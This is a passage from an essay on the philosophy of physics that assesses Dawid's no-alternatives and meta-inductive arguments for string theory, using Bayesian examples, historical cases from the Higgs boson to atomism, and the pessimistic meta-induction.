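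The example also favors the argument by treating each alternative as a separate chance for discovery. Suppose instead that all hundred depend on the same new idea, which scientists had an even chance of thinking of. They would then miss all hundred half the time. If they also had an even chance of finding the alternative when only one exists, F would raise the probability of T only from 0.039 to 0.049. Mercury's orbit is a similar case, because astronomers looking for a rival to Newton's theory in 1859 would have needed the idea of curved spacetime.

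Another weak point is assumption 2, that difficulty is independent of the number of alternatives. Herzberg (2014) proved a more general theorem without it in *A note on “The no alternatives argument”*. The proof above shows that the argument needs only the weaker condition that a failed search is less probable when there are more alternatives, even allowing for any change in difficulty. But that condition can fail too. Suppose scientists have an even chance of finding a single alternative, but a hundred exist only if the problem is so hard that the chance of finding each is 0.001. They would miss all hundred about 90% of the time, so F would lower the probability of T from 0.039 to 0.032. Quantum gravity may be like this, because the Planck scale is so far from any experiment that data rule out few theories about it, and the same lack of data makes each theory hard to develop.

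### What meta-empirical evidence needs

Dawid agrees that the argument is weak by itself, because scientists may not have been clever or diligent enough to find the alternatives. He therefore combines it with other evidence that alternatives are scarce. He sets three conditions for evidence of this kind. First, it has to include an observation about the world, not just about the theory. Second, some further hypothesis has to make that observation more probable and be positively correlated with the theory's viability (agreement with all obtainable data in a stated regime). Third, the theory has to make predictions, at least once physicists understand it well enough, so that its viability is not trivial.

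In the no-alternatives argument, the further hypothesis is that few alternatives to the theory exist. It is less clear that the argument meets the condition about observing the world, since a failed search is partly a fact about the people searching. Dawid counts a failed search as an observation of the world because its outcome is contingent and nobody could learn it by examining the theory alone.

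He thinks two other kinds of evidence meet his conditions: the success of similar theories in the same field, and a theory's unexpected ability to explain things it was not designed to explain. He thinks two or three of these arguments together can lead people with a wide range of priors to a fairly high credence. A record of success is especially useful because scientists' incompetence could explain their failure to find alternatives but not a run of successful predictions.

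Dawid compares meta-empirical evidence to testimony. Enough reliable witnesses can entitle someone to take a fact for granted, although direct observation is still the best check. He adds that meta-empirical evidence has never conclusively confirmed a theory in any field of science, and he doesn't expect it to do so in physics.

### How contrived the priors have to be

Menon (2018), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, objects that the theorem cannot guarantee more than negligible confirmation, which is of little use to Dawid's project. He thinks the argument has a significant effect only if someone adjusts the priors to produce one. If the priors for zero and one alternative in the worked example are 0.0001 and 0.0004 instead of 0.01 and 0.04, and the two levels of difficulty are still equally likely, F raises the probability of T only from 0.0102 to 0.0112.

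Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replies that the necessary priors are plausible in a successful research field. If physicists in a field have often developed theories that later passed their tests, it would be strange to assume that most of the field's problems have a hundred solutions, because physicists would then usually have arrived at a wrong one. If such a record justifies priors of 0.3 for no alternatives, 0.3 for one and 0.4 for a hundred, then with the same uncertainty about difficulty, F would raise the probability of T from 0.45 to 0.69.

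These priors are not contrived, so Dawid has an answer to Menon. But in this example the field's record contributes more than the failed search, because it raises the probability of T from 0.039 to 0.45 before anyone considers F. Dawid and colleagues had already suggested taking the priors for a new theory from similar, tested theories, though they admitted they had only sketched how to do this. The strength of the no-alternatives argument for string theory therefore depends heavily on whether string theory is similar enough to the successes of particle physics.

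### An empiricist's objection

van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.’s [2015] No Alternatives Argument*, challenges assumption 4, that a theory's probability depends on how many alternatives it has. He rejects three possible justifications for it. The first is that scientists with fewer theories to choose from are more likely to choose the right one, but van Basshuysen points out that scientists don't choose theories at random, and in this case they have only one. The second is that a theory deserves more credence because scientists settled on it, but this is an appeal to authority, which is itself non-empirical evidence. The third is to divide probability equally among all the possible theories, as the worked example does, but he sees no reason to give a theory that scientists have grounds for believing the same probability as hypotheses that nobody has thought of. He concludes that the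 proof begs the question, because an empiricist who rejected non-empirical evidence beforehand would have no reason to accept assumption 4.

Van Basshuysen also offers a counterexample. Ten rival hypotheses each have a probability of 0.1. A background claim follows from the first five and conflicts with the other five, so its probability is 0.5. Scientists then eliminate the first hypothesis, which lowers the background claim's probability to 4/9. He argues that this drop should count against hypotheses 2 to 5, and he gives each of them a probability of about 0.099, which is lower than before even though they now have fewer rivals.

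The counterexample fails because it counts the same information twice. Once the first hypothesis is ruled out, Bayes' rule gives each of the other nine a probability of 1/9, or about 0.11, and that result already includes the lower probability of the background claim. Van Basshuysen's nine figures add up to about 1.01, but the probabilities of nine hypotheses must add up to 1 if exactly one of them is true.

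His general objection is better, since the proof does not start from premises that every empiricist must accept. But assumption 4 is hard to reject consistently. Anyone who doubts string theory because physicists may have overlooked many rivals already thinks that more rivals would make it less likely to be right. Dawid argues that trust in well-tested theories relies on the same idea. If endless plausible theories fitted the data so far but disagreed about the next experiment, scientists would have no reason to expect their own theory to predict its result correctly. An empiricist who expects tested theories to keep working therefore has some reason to accept assumption 4.

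### The rivals to string theory

The theorem applies only if scientists have found no alternatives. Rovelli (2016), in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation*, replies that alternatives to string theory exist, and that supporters of loop quantum gravity think their own theory is the one without alternatives. In his view, any theory has no alternatives under suitable assumptions, and those assumptions may be wrong.

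Wolf (2023), in *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment*, sets out the assumptions that make the case for string theory most plausible. They are that the quantum principles and symmetries behind the Standard Model, the tested theory of particles and forces, hold down to the smallest scales, as do causality and the rule that the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to 1. Given these assumptions, there are good reasons to think that replacing point particles with strings is the only way to extend the methods of particle physics to gravity. But physicists may have to revise one of these principles at the Planck scale, or add an unknown one.

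The assumptions also limit how high the final credence can be. Suppose string theory can be adequate only if the assumptions are all true, and the probability of that is 0.3. If the failed search would justify a credence of 0.67 in the theory given the assumptions, then the final credence should be 0.67 × 0.3, or about 0.2. Recent attempts to prove that strings are unique under stated assumptions could raise the 0.67 but not the 0.3. Rovelli reports that the string theorist Joseph Polchinski put the probability that string theory is correct at 98.5%. If the theory cannot be correct without the assumptions, Polchinski would have had to give at least that probability to all the assumptions being true.

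Dawid and colleagues require an alternative to predict the outcomes of future experiments, so a defender might say that loop quantum gravity doesn't count because it is unfinished. But Dawid acknowledges that physicists do not yet understand string theory well enough to derive specific predictions from it either. If a theory qualifies because physicists expect it to make predictions eventually, loop quantum gravity should qualify too.

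People can also eliminate a rival by setting a standard that it fails. Some defenders of MOND dismiss dark matter as unscientific, arguing that no observation could refute it. That would leave MOND as the only theory of how galaxies rotate. Someone who rejects the standard has no reason to accept that MOND lacks alternatives.

Oriti (2017), a quantum gravity theorist, argues in *No alternative to proliferation* that physicists should construct as many alternatives as possible to the leading theory and develop them far enough that they could replace it. Merely imaginable alternatives are too easy to come by to be a reason for caution, and poorly developed ones do not seriously test the leading theory. A theory can also become dominant by chance, or because it has attracted more attention, before its competitors' strengths have had time to emerge.

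By the theorem, a community that puts most of its effort into one theory is unlikely to find any given alternative, so its failure to find one is weak evidence. If physicists found the no-alternatives argument convincing and stopped looking, further years without a rival would not strengthen it. Dawid (2020), in *Meta-Empirical Confirmation*, argues that taking this kind of evidence seriously is a reason to pursue alternative research programmes rather than suppress them.

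Wolf thinks the argument is premature even for cosmic inflation, because physicists have not finished assessing the alternatives to it. It is at least as premature for quantum gravity, where none of the rival theories is complete.

### From viability to unobservable posits

Even a sound no-alternatives argument would not establish that strings exist, because T is only the claim that the theory agrees with observation. Dawid and colleagues explain that if T were the claim that H is true, one could always construct infinitely many alternatives that no observation could distinguish from H, for example by adding a variable with no physical meaning. They avoid this problem by limiting T to empirical adequacy and counting theories with identical predictions as one.

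Dawid and colleagues count theories as one when their predictions agree, and they apply this rule even to two famous versions of quantum mechanics. In the Copenhagen version, a particle generally has no exact position until someone measures it. In the version that Louis de Broglie and David Bohm developed, a particle always has an exact position, and a wave guides its motion. Because the two versions count as one theory so long as their predictions agree, a long failure to find an alternative to that theory would be no evidence about whether unmeasured particles have exact positions.

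Van Basshuysen doubts that the restriction to adequacy is necessary, since the counting rule already deals with empirically identical rivals. But the rule only removes these rivals from the count, so a theory with no alternatives in this sense may still have several versions that contradict one another about what exists. Versions of Newton's theory, for example, disagree about whether there is absolute space.

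In his later work, Dawid defines confirmation in terms of viability instead of truth. He points out that some extremely successful theories are probably not strictly true. Physicists get accurate predictions from quantum field theory by adding up the first terms of a series, although they strongly suspect that the whole series does not converge. The Standard Model does not include gravity, so physicists regard it as an approximation to some deeper theory. Philosophers also disagree widely about how likely even a well-tested theory is to be true, and Dawid wants a probability that people can connect to data whatever their philosophical views.

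A theory can be viable in a limited regime and still be seriously wrong about what exists. Newton's theory gives accurate results for slow objects in weak gravity, but general relativity replaces his gravitational force with curved spacetime. String theory could likewise be viable at every energy colliders can reach simply because it reproduces the theories physicists already use there. A claim that string theory is viable bears on whether strings exist only if it covers a regime where strings would affect the data.

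It would also take a reason to believe the theory's account of what lies behind the data. Because a true theory must be empirically adequate,

P(H is true) = P(T) × P(H is true | T)

The no-alternatives argument can raise the first factor but not the second, since the search was only for theories with different predictions. Suppose it raised P(T) to 0.67. Someone who gives an adequate theory of this kind an even chance of being true should then have a credence of about 0.33 in H, while someone who gives it a 0.1 chance should have a credence of about 0.07.

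The second factor can be above zero even if there are infinitely many equivalent rivals. A person could give a probability of 0.9 to the simplest version of an adequate theory and 0.05, 0.025, 0.0125 and so on to the others, which add up to 0.1. Realists can reasonably say that a version with a pointless extra variable deserves very little credence, but that judgement comes from their views about simplicity and explanation rather than from the failure to find alternatives. It is also less helpful when there are several serious versions, as with the dual descriptions in string theory.

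A realist who uses the no-miracles argument to get from viability to truth needs predictions that have already succeeded, and the failure to find alternatives is at best a reason to expect future successes. *No-Miracles-argumentet utan vetenskaplig realism* (“The no-miracles argument without scientific realism”; Dawid 2018) instead attributes scientific success to strong limits on how many theories can fit the available data. If only a few can, scientists have a good chance of arriving at one that predicts correctly, whether or not it is right about unobservable things. On this account, the scarcity of alternatives that makes string theory more likely to be viable would also explain any predictive success it had, without the need to suppose that strings exist.

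## Arguing from the fate of earlier untested theories

If physicists' predictions succeed because the number of possible theories is strongly limited, then theories that physicists trusted before testing them should mostly have passed their tests. Dawid's meta-inductive argument uses the historical record of such theories as evidence. If theories of a certain kind have tended to be viable, a new theory of the same kind is more likely to be viable too.

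Judging an untested theory by the fate of earlier ones is much like a bank judging a borrower with no credit history by how similar borrowers have behaved. How much the bank learns depends on how complete its records are and which borrowers it treats as similar.

### From a track record to a prior

Failing to find alternatives to a theory is better evidence if alternatives were likely to be scarce, and a track record can help show whether they were. In the earlier example, a theory had a 1% chance of having no alternatives, a 4% chance of having one and a 95% chance of having a hundred. If these figures apply to a whole field, there is a 5% chance that the field is tight, meaning each theory in it has at most one alternative, and a 95% chance that it is loose, meaning each has a hundred. A theory's probability of being viable is (0.01 × 1 + 0.04 × 0.5)/0.05 = 0.6 in a tight field and 1/101,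 or about 0.01, in a loose one.

Now physicists test one theory from the field, and it succeeds. By Bayes' rule,

P(tight | success) = (0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.0099) ≈ 0.76

The probability that the next theory is viable rises from 0.039 to about 0.46. If that theory fails, the probability that the following one is viable drops to 0.34. After a second failure, it drops to 0.21.

A single success has so much influence because it would be extremely unlikely in a loose field. The example exaggerates the effect because it allows only two kinds of field and treats all the problems in a field as alike. But it shows why people argue so hard about which theories belong in the record.

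### Unexpected explanations

Dawid's third argument concerns theories that explain more than their inventors intended. Suppose a field has ten problems, each of which at least one possible theory can solve. If only two theories are possible, they must solve at least five problems each on average, so a theory designed for one problem will probably solve others. If a thousand are possible, there is no reason to expect this. An unexpected explanation is therefore a sign that few theories are possible.

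String theory is the obvious example, since it turned out to include gravity without anyone having planned it. Polchinski (2015), in *String theory to the rescue*, adds that the theory later helped with decades-old puzzles about black holes, which were far from its original purpose.

The weakness of this argument is that a theory may solve a second problem because the two problems have a hidden connection, rather than because very few theories are possible. Dawid accepts that such a connection would be no reason to trust a specific theory.

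A known rival also undermines the argument. In *MOND and meta-empirical theory assessment*, De Baerdemaeker and Dawid (2022) treat the case for MOND, a modified law of gravity, as an attempt at this kind of reasoning. They conclude that MOND's unexpected successes do not provide the support its defenders want, because dark matter is a known alternative. A string theorist who agrees has to explain why loop quantum gravity doesn't weaken the case for string theory in the same way. One possible answer is that loop quantum gravity does not try to unify gravity with the other forces, so it is not a solution to the same problem.

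Dawid thinks none of his three arguments provides significant support alone. A track record makes a failed search for alternatives more convincing. The record is useful only if the new theory resembles the old ones, and the failed search suggests counting only past theories that also seemed to lack alternatives. String theory is much harder and less well understood than its predecessors, so physicists may have lost their ability to judge what alternatives exist. Dawid thinks the theory's unexpected explanations suggest that physicists still understand the area well enough to judge.

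All three arguments rely on the same claim, that there are few alternatives. They can therefore reinforce one another, but relying on the same claim also limits their combined support. In the example above, someone certain that there are few alternatives would still give the next theory a probability of only 0.6.

### The Higgs boson and the atom

Dawid's best example of trust that proved justified is the Higgs mechanism. Several physicists proposed it in 1964, and Peter Higgs pointed out that it implied a new particle. Physicists had trusted the mechanism almost unanimously for decades before the Large Hadron Collider's two main experiments announced the particle's discovery in July 2012, at a mass of about 125 GeV.

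Woit (2014), in *String Theory and Post-Empiricism*, finds the Higgs example very hard to take seriously. The Higgs mechanism was part of the Standard Model, which had passed precise and exhaustive tests. The model had predicted the W and Z particles, which were found in 1983 with about the expected masses. By early 2012, measurements of other particles implied that, if the Standard Model was right, the Higgs boson should weigh less than roughly 150 GeV. Woit adds that physicists did have several alternatives, such as technicolor, which replaced the Higgs boson with new particles bound by a new force. The alternatives were more complicated and had no evidence in their favour.

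Dawid can answer in part that the tests supported the Higgs boson only if no other theory could give the same results without it, so physicists had to make some judgement about alternatives. But Woit is right that the two cases differ mainly because the Higgs boson was the last untested part of a theory whose other parts had passed many tests, whereas none of string theory's distinctive parts has passed any.

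Atoms are a less straightforward case. John Dalton made them the basis of his chemistry in 1808, but *Scientific Realism and Classical Physics* (2008) reports that most nineteenth-century chemists used atoms and molecules as devices for bringing order to chemical reactions. Physicists then developed the kinetic theory, which explains how gases behave by the motion of their molecules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atomism from the 17th to the 20th Century* credits the theory with impressive empirical success from 1860 until at least 1885. For example, James Clerk Maxwell derived the surprising result that a gas's viscosity does not depend on its density and then confirmed it by experiment.

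The kinetic theory also had problems, such as predicting the wrong heat capacities for some gases. Thermodynamics could deal with many of the same phenomena without assuming that molecules exist. Leading scientists including Wilhelm Ostwald, Pierre Duhem and Ernst Mach still rejected atoms at the end of the nineteenth century. Van Fraassen (2009) notes that scholars disagree about why. The historian Stephen Brush thought the critics were mainly reacting against mechanistic science, while the philosopher Penelope Maddy considers the dispute purely scientific.

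Jean Perrin had already argued for molecules in 1903, five years before the measurements that made him famous. In 1905 Einstein worked out how far a small grain in a liquid should wander as molecules knock it about:

⟨x²⟩ = RTt / (3πηaN)

Here ⟨x²⟩ is the average squared distance the grain moves in one direction in time t, R is the gas constant, T the temperature, η the liquid's viscosity and a the grain's radius. N is Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard quantity of any substance. Everything in the formula except N could be measured directly, so Perrin's team tracked grains of resin under a microscope and calculated N. They got roughly 7 × 10²³, close to the modern value of 6.02 × 10²³. A different experiment, measuring how the number of grains fell with height, gave a similar number.

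Ostwald changed his mind about atoms after experiments by Perrin and J. J. Thomson, but Duhem never did, as Achinstein (2007) recounts in *Atom's Empirical Eve*. Einstein later blamed the sceptics' philosophical prejudices. Perrin was more generous, remarking in 1913 that their doubts had been "both legitimate and undeniably useful" (quoted in *On Einstein's Doctoral Thesis*).

Dawid (2020), in *The Role of Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment in the Acceptance of Atomism*, argues that the episode changed scientists' minds about whether unobservable objects could be discovered. Most did not think so in the nineteenth century, but by the early twentieth they did. He connects the change to judgements about the research process that scientists had implicitly begun to treat as part of confirmation. If he is right, Perrin's results were convincing partly because scientists had come to doubt that a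 theory without molecules could account for them.

Atomism does not fit neatly into a record of untested theories. Before 1908, the kinetic theory had already passed several tests, and scientists still disagreed about whether to trust it. Maxwell's confidence in molecules turned out to be justified, but anyone who counts it as a success for scientists' judgement should also count Ostwald's doubts as a failure.

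### Proton decay and supersymmetry

In 1974 Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed a theory that merged the strong, weak and electromagnetic forces into one. Physicists call its simplest version minimal SU(5), after the symmetry it uses. The theory explained why the proton's electric charge exactly balances the electron's, though it had not been designed to do so.

Minimal SU(5) also implied that quarks could turn into lighter particles such as positrons, so protons should eventually decay. The usual estimates put a proton's average lifetime a little under 10³⁰ years, and even generous ones did not go far above 10³¹. Physicists can test this by watching many protons at once. A thousand tonnes of water contains about 3 × 10³² protons, so a lifetime of 10³⁰ years would mean around 300 decays a year. In 1983 a detector in an Ohio salt mine found no sign of the expected decay into a positron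 and a pion, which put the lifetime for that decay above about 6 × 10³¹ years and ruled out the minimal theory. A 2020 analysis from Japan's Super-Kamiokande detector raised the limit to 2.4 × 10³⁴ years.

Supersymmetry is a more recent disappointment. Many physicists expected its heavy partner particles to have masses below about 1,000 GeV, because much heavier ones would do less to explain why the Higgs boson is so light. By the early 2020s, experiments at the Large Hadron Collider had ruled out partners of the gluon (the carrier of the strong force) below about 2,200 GeV and partners of the top quark below about 1,200 GeV in the most commonly studied models. Supersymmetry may still be true, since heavier partners could exist, but many physicists were wrong about where they would find them.

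Rovelli counts this failure directly against string theory, along with three others. He says string theorists also predicted a negative cosmological constant (the energy of empty space, which turned out to be positive), deviations from Newton's law of gravity at distances below a millimetre, and black holes at the collider. String theory is flexible enough to survive all four failures, but each one must lower its probability, because a success would have raised it.

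Rovelli's logic is correct, but he does not show that the drop in credence is as large as he thinks. If each failure cut the odds on string theory by a fifth, all four together would lower a credence of 0.1 to about 0.04. The drop may be even smaller, because the deviations from Newton's law and the black holes were both predicted by models with unusually large extra dimensions, so those two failures are not fully independent. Supersymmetry matters more as evidence about physicists' judgement, since many of them trusted it for reasons like those that string theorists give.

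Some theories are hard to count as either successes or failures. In 1960 J. J. Sakurai proposed a theory of the strong force that implied new particles, and experimenters soon found particles that matched. Sakurai had taken them to be the fundamental carriers of the force, but they turned out to consist of quarks. Ruiz de Olano uses Sakurai's theory to argue that Dawid makes non-empirical confirmation too central to his account of physics.

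### Which theories count as similar

The record of earlier theories can make string theory look probable or improbable, depending on which theories one compares it with. Polchinski lists five particles that physicists predicted from the Standard Model before finding them: the gluon, the W, the Z, the top quark and the Higgs boson. Critics can list four proposals beyond the Standard Model whose predicted effects did not appear where supporters hoped: minimal SU(5), technicolor, supersymmetry at collider energies and large extra dimensions.

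Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to turn such counts into probabilities. After s successes in n trials, it assigns a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) to success on the next trial.

| Theories grouped with string theory | Successes | Probability for the next one |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that completed the Standard Model | 5 of 5 | 0.86 |
| Proposals beyond the Standard Model | 0 of 4 | 0.17 |
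| Both groups together | 5 of 9 | 0.55 |
| The Standard Model counted as a single success | 1 of 1 | 0.67 |

These counts are illustrative, and adding or removing a few cases could change them. The last row allows for all five particles having come from the same theory, since they may not be five separate signs of good judgement.

Polchinski offers a good reason for grouping string theory with the successes. Enrico Fermi's early theory of the weak force had the same mathematical problem as gravity. In suitable units, the strength of each force at a distance d is a constant divided by d², so it grows without limit at short distances and the calculations give infinities. Spreading the interaction out in space would remove the infinities, but special relativity then requires spreading it out in time too, which usually ruins the theory by letting effects precede their causes or by making probabilities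 add up to something other than 1. Physicists found a consistent way to spread out the weak interaction, which led them to predict the W, Z and Higgs bosons. For gravity, Polchinski says, replacing points with strings was the first approach that worked.

The comparison is strongest as an argument that something new must happen at short distances. Before 2012, physicists could calculate that without a Higgs boson or some substitute, their theory would break down at around 1,000 GeV, within the collider's reach. They were therefore confident of finding something, although they did not know exactly what. Gravity's infinities similarly suggest that current theories fail near the Planck scale, but they don't show that string theory is the right replacement. Polchinski acknowledges that the gap between the Planck scale and the distances the collider can probe, about sixteen powers of ten, is far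 larger than any that theorists have crossed before.

Hetzroni, in *Theory Construction and The Projectability of Meta-Inductive Arguments*, looks for a general rule about which similarities between past and new theories matter. He starts from a puzzle by Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green, but each is also "grue", meaning green if examined before some future date and blue otherwise. The evidence fits both descriptions, yet only "green" is a sensible basis for predicting the color of emeralds examined after that date. Past theories also fit many descriptions, and some of these are no basis for predicting whether a new theory will succeed. For example, some successful theories were proposed in leap years, but that is no reason to trust a theory because it is proposed in a leap year such as 2028.

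Hetzroni answers that a similarity must involve something that contributed to the earlier theories' success, preferably the way their inventors used evidence. Shared mathematics is not enough. Dawid groups string theory with the Standard Model partly because both use gauge symmetries, a kind of mathematical symmetry that fixes how forces act. But physicists can extend the same successful method in different directions. In 1956 Ryoyu Utiyama applied gauge symmetry to gravity and arrived at general relativity. In 1961 Tom Kibble applied it to a larger group of symmetries and got a theory in which spacetime can twist as well as curve, though nobody can yet detect the difference between the two theories.

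A supporter of loop quantum gravity can also make a meta-inductive argument, starting from general relativity instead of particle physics. General relativity succeeded without assuming a fixed background spacetime, and loop quantum gravity keeps that feature. Hetzroni thinks judging between such arguments requires detailed historical work on each case. Until someone does that work, a track record gives only weak reasons to prefer string theory to its rivals.

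### Remembered successes and forgotten failures

People are also more likely to remember theories that succeeded. Suppose physicists had strongly trusted twenty untested theories, of which five succeeded. If people remembered all the successes but only one failure in five, they would count five successes and three failures, a success rate of 63% when the real rate was 25%.

According to *Conceptual Challenges on the Road to the Multiverse* (2019), announcements of a revolution in physics have been wrong much more often than right. The paper's examples of failure include geometrodynamics, an attempt to build all of physics from curved spacetime, and Geoffrey Chew's bootstrap, which held that no particle is more fundamental than any other. But these examples are also selected, and nobody seems to have listed all the theories that physicists trusted before testing them, so neither side can give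 a reliable success rate.

Failures can also take much longer to be recorded than successes. A discovery settles a case at once, as the detection of the Higgs boson did in 2012. When a search finds nothing, supporters can often move the prediction to a higher energy, and the theory is then counted as unresolved. Leaving out such theories makes the success rate look higher than it is.

Counting only theories that seemed to have no alternatives, as Dawid proposes, would make it harder to pick only favourable examples. But the standard must apply at the same level of detail to every theory. Dawid counts the Higgs mechanism as a success in its general form, without requiring physicists to have known which version was right. At that level, the unification of forces is still unresolved. If unification counts as a failure because its simplest version, minimal SU(5), was wrong, then the Higgs mechanism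 should also be judged by a specific version, and physicists had several to choose from.

### Whether the record is counted twice

The philosopher Cristin Chall objects that the meta-inductive argument from an older theory's success adds nothing, because when a new theory grows out of a successful one, scientists already take the older theory's predictions into account in the usual way. Chall also points out that Dawid's three arguments depend on one another, so the failure of one casts doubt on the rest.

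Evidence for general relativity supports the part of a new theory that reproduces it, but not the theory's untested additions. The meta-inductive argument concerns those additions, because it is based on how often physicists' steps beyond tested theories have succeeded. That record could change the probability that the additions are true, so the charge that the argument is idle is too strong.

But a physicist may count particle theorists' successes twice, first to justify a high initial credence in string theory and then to raise it further. Chall's point about dependence is also fair, because without a relevant track record Dawid has a much weaker reply to someone who thinks physicists have simply failed to find the alternatives.

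Woit sees a conflict in Dawid's argument. Dawid bases trust in theorists on their past success, but he also says that physics needs new methods because data have become so scarce. The earlier theorists had experiments to correct their mistakes. Unexpected explanations may show that string theorists understand their own mathematics, but they cannot replace correction by experiment.

### Polchinski's estimate

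Rovelli attributes to Polchinski a 98.5% probability for string theory, and the figure does appear in a second essay Polchinski wrote for the Munich conference that led to the collection by Dardashti and colleagues. Polchinski counted six kinds of evidence and doubled the odds for each. He did not state a prior, but the figure matches a starting point of even odds, since six doublings give odds of 64 to 1, a probability of 64/65, or 98.5%.

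Five of the six are features of the theory. It avoids gravity's infinities at short distances, its basic equations allow no choices, it derives forces from the geometry of extra dimensions, it has dual descriptions as a theory without gravity, and it accounts for the entropy of certain black holes. The sixth is that it seems to predict a multiverse, a vast universe whose regions have different physical laws. Polchinski thinks a multiverse would explain why the cosmological constant is small but not zero.

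His conclusion depends heavily on the starting odds and on whether the six pieces of evidence are independent. If they overlap enough to amount to only three, the credence is much lower.

| Prior credence in string theory | After six independent doublings | After three |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.985 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.07 |

The evidence overlaps. Polchinski himself says that the multiverse follows from two other items on the list, the fixed equations and the derivation of forces from geometry, and that puzzles about black holes largely drove the discovery of the duality. The fixed equations and dual descriptions are also mathematical features that the theory would have even if it were false of our world. They could support it indirectly, since unexpected connections suggest that few theories are possible, but they would then all be evidence for that one claim.

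The list also omits any evidence against string theory. If the missing supersymmetric particles and other failures cut the odds to a quarter, the probability would fall from 98.5% to 94% with the same prior, and from 88% to 64% with a prior of 0.1.

Polchinski called such calculations fun but beside the point, and wanted people to discuss the physics. Still, he said his real confidence was higher, at "something over 3 sigma", or more than about 99.7%. He denied that string theory had met the standard physicists require for a discovery, since nobody knew its full form.

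He also wrote that "string theory is no longer about the strings" and expected the final theory to build on string theory, perhaps with concepts that nobody yet suspects. Someone could therefore agree with his 98.5% estimate and still doubt that particles such as electrons are vibrating strings.

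## How untested theories bear on the pessimistic meta-induction

Physicists have sometimes trusted untested theories that later failed, but the pessimistic meta-induction concerns theories that passed their tests. It holds that many successful theories of the past proved false, so today's successful theories are probably false too. Even if this casts doubt on electrons, it doesn't cast more doubt on strings, because string theory has not passed any tests that the argument could discount.

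### Successful theories that proved false

In the 1890s, French critics were already talking about the "bankruptcy of science" because theories were replaced so quickly (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Realism and Theory Change in Science*). Laudan's *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981), the main influence on the modern debate, lists a dozen theories that were successful in their day but whose central terms, as far as anyone can now tell, refer to nothing. They include the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the humours of medicine, phlogiston, caloric and the ether. Laudan suggested that for every highly successful past theory whose terms do refer, one could find half a dozen like these.

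Laudan's best example is the ether. Nineteenth-century physicists thought light was a wave in this medium, which they believed filled all of space, and they used it to explain reflection, refraction, interference and polarisation. Fresnel's version of the theory led to the correct prediction of a bright spot in the shadow of a disc. Laudan writes, "If that does not count as empirical success, nothing does!" Maxwell thought the ether was better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in natural philosophy. Physicists gave it up after Einstein's special relativity explained the same phenomena without it.

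Caloric was a supposed fluid that flowed from hot bodies to cold ones. Scientists used it to explain conduction, radiation and the role of heat in chemical reactions. Pierre-Simon Laplace also used it to correct Newton's formula for the speed of sound, which gave about 280 metres per second in air at 0°C when the true figure is about 331. Laplace reasoned that a sound wave releases hidden caloric as it compresses the air, which warms the air and makes it push back harder. His correction multiplies Newton's figure by roughly √1.4, which gives the right answer even though heat is a form of energy and not a fluid.

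One can read Laudan's argument as an induction. If six out of seven successful past theories were false, a successful theory today has about a 6/7 probability of being false. But Laudan didn't count the theories or choose his examples at random. Moti Mizrahi drew 40 theories at random from a larger collection and found that scientists still accepted 72% of them. This gives realists little support, though, because some of the accepted theories may not have had time to fail.

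On another reading, the ether and caloric theories are counterexamples to the no-miracles argument, because they succeeded without being approximately true and without a miracle. *Beyond Structural Realism* credits Laudan with shifting attention to this link between success and truth. A single good case refutes the claim that every successful theory is approximately true, but most realists claim only that success is a reliable sign of truth, which allows exceptions. So on this reading too, it matters how many exceptions there are and how impressive their successes were.

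### The realist's filter

Realists usually respond that the induction should count only mature theories that made successful novel predictions. This excludes the theories of humours and crystalline spheres, which had nothing like the evidence for a modern theory.

Laudan anticipated this move and objected that some realists define a mature science as one in which each new theory contains its predecessor as a limiting case, which makes it true by definition that mature theories partly survive. He also thought that realists who set aside immature sciences were no longer explaining why science in general succeeds. The first objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to a filter based on novel predictions, since a prediction is right or wrong whatever later theories retain. The second matters only to realists who set out to explain all of science's successes.

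A bigger problem for realists is that some false theories pass the filter. The ether belonged to mathematical physics, which is as mature as any science, and Fresnel's bright spot was a clearly novel prediction. Timothy Lyons and Peter Vickers have since compiled longer lists of impressive successes that apparently came from false assumptions. One of Vickers's twenty cases is Arnold Sommerfeld's formula for the fine splitting of hydrogen's spectral lines. Sommerfeld derived it in 1916 by assuming that electrons orbit the nucleus in definite ellipses. Dirac's quantum theory later gave the same formula without such orbits.

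### Why an untested theory neither loses nor gains

The pessimistic meta-induction does not apply to the candidate theories of quantum gravity. Laudan's standard of success is generous, but even he expects a successful theory to have led to confirmed predictions. String theory has no confirmed predictions, so it is neither in his sample of past successes nor among the present theories his conclusion covers. The ether is not a counterexample to belief in strings either, because string theory has no such success from which to infer its truth. A historical argument against string theory would need a different basis, such as earlier untested theories.

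Being out of the argument's reach is no advantage, however. Suppose that true theories always succeed when scientists test them and that false ones succeed with a probability of 0.05. Let b be the base rate, meaning the proportion of true theories among all those that scientists consider. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a successful theory is true is

P(true | success) = b / (b + 0.05 × (1 − b))

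The table gives the result for two base rates. It also shows what happens if false theories succeed half the time.

| Base rate | Untested theory | After success, if 5% of false theories succeed | After success, if 50% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.46 |

If the counterexamples are convincing, they are a reason to move from the third column towards the fourth, but they do not affect the second. An untested theory stays at its base rate because it has had no success that could raise its probability or that Laudan could discount.

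Past theories that succeeded but were false would matter if physicists ever tested string theory. If a true theory would certainly succeed and half of all false theories would have achieved the same success, a credence of 0.1 should rise only to 0.18, compared with 0.69 if one in twenty false theories would have done so.

Magnus and Callender (2004) argue in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy* that both the no-miracles argument and the pessimistic induction leave out base rates. For example, if only one in 121 past theories had been true, the true theory would have succeeded, and so would 5% of the 120 false ones. That would give six false successful theories for each true one, which is Laudan's ratio. Success would still have been a good test of truth, and most successful theories would have been false only because true theories were so rare.

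A realist can reply that true theories are more common now. But Magnus and Callender see no neutral way to count the theories that scientists have considered, and anyone who could tell independently how many of them were true would not need the no-miracles argument. They recommend replacing "wholesale" arguments about all of science with "retail" ones about particular things, where scientists can often find the base rate. When physicists looked for the W boson, for instance, they could use independently tested theories to calculate how often other events would mimic it, but nobody has comparable evidence about strings.

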